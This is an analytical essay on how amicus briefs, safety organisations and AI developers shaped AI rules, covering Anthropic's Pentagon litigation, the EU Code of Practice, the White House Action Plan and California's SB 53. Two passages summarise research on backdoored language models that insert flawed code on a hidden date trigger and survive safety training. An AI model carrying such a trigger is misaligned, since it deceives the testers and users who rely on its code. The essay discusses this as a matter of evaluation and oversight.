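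On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company said the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision. Catholic theologians and former national security officials, including former CIA head Leon Panetta, filed in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Briefs like these may be more useful now than earlier, because a full court rehears few cases and one ground for doing so is that a question is exceptionally important, which outsiders can help to show.

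The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on the court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the second statute stands for now, although Lin has ruled the one under the first statute unlawful.

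### Why the two results are hard to compare

The two courts received similar briefs but were deciding different questions, so comparing the outcomes is not a clean test of the briefs' influence. Lin reviewed a designation, the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the government conceded that it had no legal basis for the ban. The appeals court reviewed only a designation that excluded Anthropic from the Department's own work, under a law that allows shortened procedures when a national security need is urgent.

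The courts also asked different questions at the emergency stage. Lin decided that Anthropic would probably win, while the appeals judges left that question open and compared only the harms. They thought that suspending the designation would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want, whereas Lin's order let the Department drop Claude.

The same brief could matter in one court and not in the other. On free speech, Lin asked whether the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and the employees' account of fear in their industry helps to answer that. The appeals judges, considering harm to Anthropic during the lawsuit, asked whether the company itself had been deterred, which testimony about other people's fears doesn't help to show.

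The judges also differed. President Biden appointed Lin. Two of the three appeals judges, Katsas and Neomi Rao, were Trump appointees with a record of giving weight to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Politics cannot explain everything, though, since Henderson, also a Republican appointee, recorded no dissent in April but sided with Anthropic in September.

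The two sets of briefs overlapped only partly. Microsoft, the federal employees' union and the groups supporting neither side do not appear on the Washington docket, while Panetta and 149 former judges do. With so many differences, Anthropic's win in one case and loss in the other do not show whether the briefs worked.

### Technical testimony and policy preference

The employees who backed Anthropic worked for competitors that could gain from its exclusion, which adds to their credibility. Lin counted 37 signers in March, while Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported nearly 50. They argued in one sentence of their brief that the best current models "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" and that the government should not be able to use them for mass surveillance of Americans at home.

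The first claim is partly technical. Suppose testers show a targeting system 1,000 vehicles and it labels 20 civilian ones as military. People who build such systems can confirm the count, explain why errors rise in bad weather, and judge whether the test resembles a battlefield. They have no special authority on whether 20 errors are too many. That depends partly on how many mistakes soldiers would make, which military testers know better, and partly on how many wrongful deaths the country will accept, which is for elected officials to decide.

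The second claim, about surveillance, is a policy preference, because better technology would not make it false. A more accurate system could make "cannot reliably handle targeting" false, but a model that was excellent at surveillance would give these signers more reason to object. Anthropic did have a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Engineers could testify about how often models do that.

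Lin used neither claim. She wrote that the proper military use of AI was not a question for her court, and she cited the employees only on the threat to open debate. On that subject they knew the mood of their profession first-hand, but they were a skewed sample, because anyone the measures had frightened into silence would not have signed.

On 8 April the appeals judges asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, a question on which the employees' expertise could have been more useful. The employees filed again in that court two weeks later, but the new brief had 3,282 words, exactly as many as their March one, so they had probably not added an answer.

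Specialists could also have helped to assess the government's fear of a corrupted future version. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried the second date would have missed it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and she cited no amicus on the point. An independent specialist could have told her how likely the Department's tests were to catch a hidden trigger. That testimony would have been technical, and officials would still have decided how much risk the military should accept.

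## Safety organisations and developers in the making of AI safety rules

Judges have to work with the evidence the parties bring, but lawmakers and regulators can require developers to let outside specialists test their models. Safety organisations have pressed for this requirement, while most developers want outside testing to stay voluntary. In 2025 the European Union adopted a requirement with exceptions, California's legislature removed one from a bill shortly before passing it, and the White House settled for voluntary testing. In each case, the published record is detailed enough to compare what advocates asked for with what officials wrote.

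### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause serious harm across society. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI late and left the provisions on it rather vague. A Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use this to show that it complies with the Act.

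In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. About 1,000 developers, academics, campaign groups and others took part. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the Commission asked participants to rate each measure, gave them two weeks to reply, and told them that the final Code should "reflect the different submissions as far as possible". The law firm Freshfields (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025.

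CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* reports that civil society groups wanted stricter and more detailed obligations, while industry called many of them unworkable or beyond the scope of the Act.

The Commission had already consulted on the Code that summer, so comparing later drafts with the first would miss any earlier influence. But the later drafts record the drafters' reasons unusually well. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains what the drafters changed in boxes at the end of the commitments. Most changes to the commitment on collecting evidence came from requests to clarify terms such as "scientific rigour", which fits Shapiro's finding that American agencies grant clarifications more readily than changes of substance.

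### Outside testing in four versions

| Version | What it contained on outside testing | What Microsoft asked for in response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Independent expert testing before release | – |
| December 2024 | Time, model access, engineering help and a computing budget for outside evaluators | Accept looser methods, such as rewards for people who report flaws |
| March 2025 | Separate measures on outside assessment before and after release | Encourage it, but do not require it |
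| July 2025 | Outside evaluation required, with two exemptions | – |

Under the first draft, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, developers would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, or other suitable evaluators could do the testing.

The second draft was more specific about what evaluators needed. Developers would also work towards giving more evaluators "white-box" access, which lets a tester examine a model's internal workings, or more limited "grey-box" access. A tester who can only type prompts has to guess which one triggers a hidden behaviour, such as those in the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues.

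Microsoft's replies to the second and third drafts are public because its German subsidiary filed them in the lobbying register of the Bundestag (2025), Germany's parliament. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected that the draft's "non-restrictive" access went far beyond normal practice, in which companies give a few chosen assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules.

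Its reply to the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, went further and argued that outside assessment should be optional. The Act requires evaluation without prescribing a method, and one of its recitals allows internal or external testing as appropriate. Microsoft added that qualified assessors were scarce and that nobody had yet agreed how to judge the validity of their tests. It suggested encouraging outside assessment only when three conditions all held:

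- the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones;
- the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself;
- the developer could find a qualified assessor.

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter* requires independent outside evaluation. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. These exemptions closely resemble Microsoft's first and third conditions. The drafters left out Microsoft's second condition, which would have let any large laboratory with a good testing team opt out. They also kept the requirement mandatory for signatories.

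Microsoft may not have caused the overlap, because the drafters could have seen for themselves that a rule requiring companies to hire evaluators who don't exist is unworkable. The exemption for similar models is riskier, because the developer supplies much of the evidence that its own model qualifies.

Observers disagreed during the drafting about whether the rules were getting stronger or weaker, a comparison that depends heavily on which earlier draft is used. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft considerably weaker overall than the first, but welcomed changes since the second that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, thought the third draft severely restricted external audits.

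Two other requests by Microsoft had clearer results. The second draft set numerical targets, including one for the engineering time that developers spend on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities during tests. For the highest-risk evaluations, this time was to average 75% of the time spent on the company's largest project outside safety. Microsoft objected to fixed percentages of engineering hours, and the drafters dropped the numerical targets from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A safety organisation might also have doubted that target, since a company could meet it by assigning many inexperienced engineers. Microsoft also wanted to move "harmful manipulation" off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but the drafters kept it on.

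### Access to the drafters

Campaigners argued that developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that oppose corporate lobbying, drew on interviews and lobbying papers to conclude that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

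The third draft supports part of this complaint. It lists the survey, working group meetings and "provider workshops" as sources of feedback, so developers had a channel of their own. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, add that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting ended. The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies supporting the process had conflicts of interest, Euronews reported.

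Developers had some of this access for a legitimate reason. Only they can say what a test would cost them or how they store a model, and the AI Act gives them the leading role in the Code. Meetings with developers were probably necessary, but the Commission could have published the minutes, or let evaluators attend when the subject was external evaluation.

Developers also had bargaining power because the Code was voluntary. If none of them had signed, the Commission would have had to assess each company's own method of compliance or write common rules itself. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, 24 providers had signed by early 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta still refused. Some weakening of the Code may have been necessary to get those signatures.

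In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what the legislators had agreed, ANSA (2025) reported. Project DISCO, a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, accused the drafters of going beyond the scope agreed for the Act. Both sides had reason to complain loudly while the text could still change, so their complaints do not show that it was balanced.

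The experts who wrote the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" in a statement published with it. They also asked the Commission for things the Code could not provide, including a reporting channel for whistleblowers and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. They had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might soon cover hundreds of models.

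### Ten thousand answers to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. President Trump had called for the plan in a January executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted all the comments with a language model and read 45 closely. The model discarded 485 as too vague or off-topic, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!"

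| Group | Responses |
|---|---|
| Big Tech, a list of 16 large companies | 16 |
| Small Tech, including venture capital firms | 249 |
| Civil society | 9,318 |
| Discarded | 485 |

The "civil society" group includes individuals, universities, governments, non-technology companies such as PepsiCo, and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies. The figure of 9,318 therefore does not measure support for safety organisations or for any position.

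They also labelled each response with up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" for those who wanted speed and little regulation. Two language models agreed on about 85% of these labels in a trial, which suggests the labelling was consistent, although both models could make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues found that large developers and venture capital firms mostly wanted light regulation, though Anthropic was a notable exception on safety. Another 463 responses received only one label. Most of these were hostile to AI, and their most common theme was that companies had stolen creative work.

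The White House published the plan in July 2025. The table compares it with some of the requests.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | Partly met: agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Support openly released models | Meta, IBM | Met |
| Keep the government's AI testing institute | Anthropic | Met, under a new name |
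| Require tests if models pose critical national security risks | Anthropic | Not met: the government would evaluate models in partnership with developers |
| Tighten controls on exports of AI technology | Anthropic | Largely met for advanced chips |
| Legally enforceable audits for bias | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Not met: the plan called for removing references to diversity from federal guidance on AI risk |
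| Stronger protection for creators | Many individuals | Not addressed |

Developers got more of what they asked for than civil rights groups or artists did, but this is weak evidence that their submissions persuaded anyone. The order that began the process had already committed the government to deregulation, so companies that wanted light regulation were asking for what officials already intended to do.

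The testing institute's survival is more likely to reflect advocates' influence, because it was less predictable. In February 2025 Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But officials worried about foreign models and cyberattacks had their own reasons to keep the institute.

Officials did not have to explain which comments they accepted, and the plan is not binding. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that three executive orders published alongside it do bind federal agencies. The orders concern ideological bias in AI that the government buys, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

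### California's expert group

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo annual outside audits and face liability for some disasters. Several safety organisations had sponsored or supported it. Newsom said he wanted rules based on evidence and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

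The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. It recommended more openness from developers, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent assessment of risks.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already promoting a much smaller bill, SB 53. Its text changed as follows.

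| Stage of SB 53 | Main contents |
|---|---|
| February 2025, before the report | Protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster |
| July 2025, after the report | Added published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits from 2030 |
| September 2025, as signed | Kept the frameworks and incident reports, and dropped the audits |

The timing suggests that the report influenced the July additions, and Wiener presented them as following from it. But SB 1047 had contained safety plans, incident reports and audits a year earlier, so the experts supplied few new ideas. They probably made old ones acceptable to a governor who had vetoed them. Wiener had added whistleblower protection in February, before the group had published even a draft, so that part cannot have come from the report.

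Requirements for outside testing ended up weaker in California than in the EU. California's final law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to use any. The independent experts in Brussels drafted the text, while those in California could only advise legislators, who also had to satisfy the governor and negotiate with industry. Two cases are not enough to establish that the experts' different roles caused the difference in requirements. The EU requirement also binds only companies that chose to sign the Code.

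Developers disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it in September, after the legislature had removed the audits. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or agreed to federal testing. The legislature granted a small part of this request by allowing state officials to accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

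### Experts chosen by officials and experts who choose themselves

The California group started with a question, had to publish its reasoning for a government that might not like it, and invited criticism of a draft. Its experts did not have to agree with a conclusion before joining, as members of a coalition that files a brief do, so a reader can learn more from the group's process than from a list of signatures.

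But officials can choose experts whose views they like. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 a few weeks before Newsom vetoed it, and co-founded an AI start-up that year. A safety organisation could reasonably have suspected that the governor wanted support for his veto. The group's recommendations make this less worrying, since they moved state policy back towards regulation. Li also worked with Chayes, Cuéllar and a large team of co-authors, which limited any one person's influence.

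Separate expert groups do not always provide independent judgment. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, both Stanford researchers, served as vice-chairs for the EU Code and helped write the California report. Few people understand both the models and the law, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But when the two documents agree, a third government should not count them as two separate expert opinions.

Neither group had general access to developers' unpublished test results. Governments could give appointed experts access under a duty of confidentiality, which would be hard to arrange for hundreds of commenters. That access would make official panels far more useful on questions where developers hold most of the evidence.

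### Former employees in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Safety organisations have also gone to court. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued to stop it from becoming a conventional company. In December 2024 Encode, an AI policy group that later co-sponsored SB 53, asked to file a brief supporting the part of Musk's request for a preliminary injunction that sought to block the restructuring (Encode, *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, 2024). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but refused the injunction in March 2025.

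Twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, tried next. They argued that the non-profit's control was central to the company's mission and had helped it to recruit them. One described the company's charter and mission as "a facade". OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that its non-profit was "not going anywhere" in substance and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, which already had the kind of for-profit structure OpenAI was planning. The former employees had first-hand knowledge, but those at a competitor may also have had an interest in the result.

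The judge refused the former OpenAI employees' brief in a footnote, which *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reproduces. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues before her. She was deciding whether to dismiss parts of the lawsuit, and at that stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true, so more facts from outsiders could not help. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post added that Musk's lawyers could have obtained evidence from the employees directly, instead of letting them avoid the rules of evidence through a brief.

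This was a stricter approach to amicus facts than the Supreme Court has often taken. It protected OpenAI from untested accusations, but it also meant that the judge could not use what the people with the most relevant experience had said in their amicus brief. A sworn statement for one of the parties would have exposed them to cross-examination and given their account more weight.

The case went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. As Fortune (2026) notes, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit structure, so the lawsuit ended without resolving the question that concerned the former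 employees.

Advocates may have had more effect outside the courtroom. In April 2025 a group of former employees, academics and others published a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Less than two weeks later OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control of the business after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Both officials had been examining the plan for months, and Delaware's attorney general had told the court so in 2024. The letter may have strengthened their position, but the officials probably mattered more because they had the legal power to object.

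Filing a brief also carried a legal risk. OpenAI later served subpoenas for documents on Encode and several other non-profits that had criticised it. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that the company had demanded private messages about the state bill SB 53 and was trying to intimidate critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it was reasonable to ask who had funded a group that joined Musk's side of a lawsuit. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. The question about funding was fair, but OpenAI did not need messages about the bill to answer it. A small group that expects such a demand may decide not to file a brief.

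### What studies of capture have found

Regulatory capture happens when companies steer the policy that governs them towards their own interests and away from the public's. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

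| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund and shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials can learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious people and firms | 7 |
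| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

The interviews help identify channels of influence, but they record what experts believed, not how often officials gave way. The 17 experts work in the same field, so they may share a belief because they know the same few examples.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies bury officials in technical material, as Wagner's theory of information capture predicts. They used language models to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for comment about AI. If the theory held, companies' comments should have contained the most evidence. But in comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did, and universities cited about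 eight times as much research.

Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informal comments while their associations make the legal case. They also found no reliable difference between companies and other groups in how often they cited their own work. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made more than half of the self-citations.

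Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture AI policy. That is a fair reading of what companies put in writing, but a developer's main advantage is unpublished evidence, such as internal test results, and a company that withholds it will also have few citations. The study left out reports attached to comments, where some companies may put their data. Citation counts cannot show which comments officials believed or what developers told them in private.

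### Criticism of safety organisations and their donors

Critics make a similar accusation against safety organisations. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The critics it quoted thought the network steered officials towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to leading AI companies. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

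Horizon replied that host offices chose its fellows and that it did not direct their work. This answers the charge that a donor gives orders, but a donor can still influence policy by choosing which young experts can afford to work in government, which changes the arguments officials hear every day. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought that companies influenced policy through agenda-setting, and a donor can do the same.

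Defenders also say that industry has far more money. Meta alone spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. This argument is weaker for research and staffing, where a few safety-minded donors are among the largest funders. An official may meet dozens of corporate lobbyists and still get most of the seemingly independent research on catastrophic risk from groups that share a donor. Coefficient Giving, one of these donors, publishes its grants, so officials can check which groups it funds.

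Critics also say that safety rules protect large developers from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that public demands for safety rules can expose people to capture because lawmakers turn to dominant technology companies for expertise.

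The economic worry is sound in principle, because a rule that costs every developer the same would favour the largest companies, whatever their motives for supporting it. If complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue and half for one with $10 million.

SB 53 mostly avoids this problem, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in reply to Sacks. A start-up near the threshold could still face costs as it grows, and Anthropic gains in reputation from a law that requires what it already does. But if the accusation were right, large developers would want the law, and OpenAI, Google and Meta did not campaign for it.

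The criticism about shared assumptions is harder to answer. Safety organisations with the same donor often hire from the same fellowships and cite the same researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent groups. The same is true of trade associations with overlapping members. Coefficient Giving could reduce the problem by paying sceptics to check its grantees' forecasts, and developers could help by giving outside researchers the test results needed to check them.
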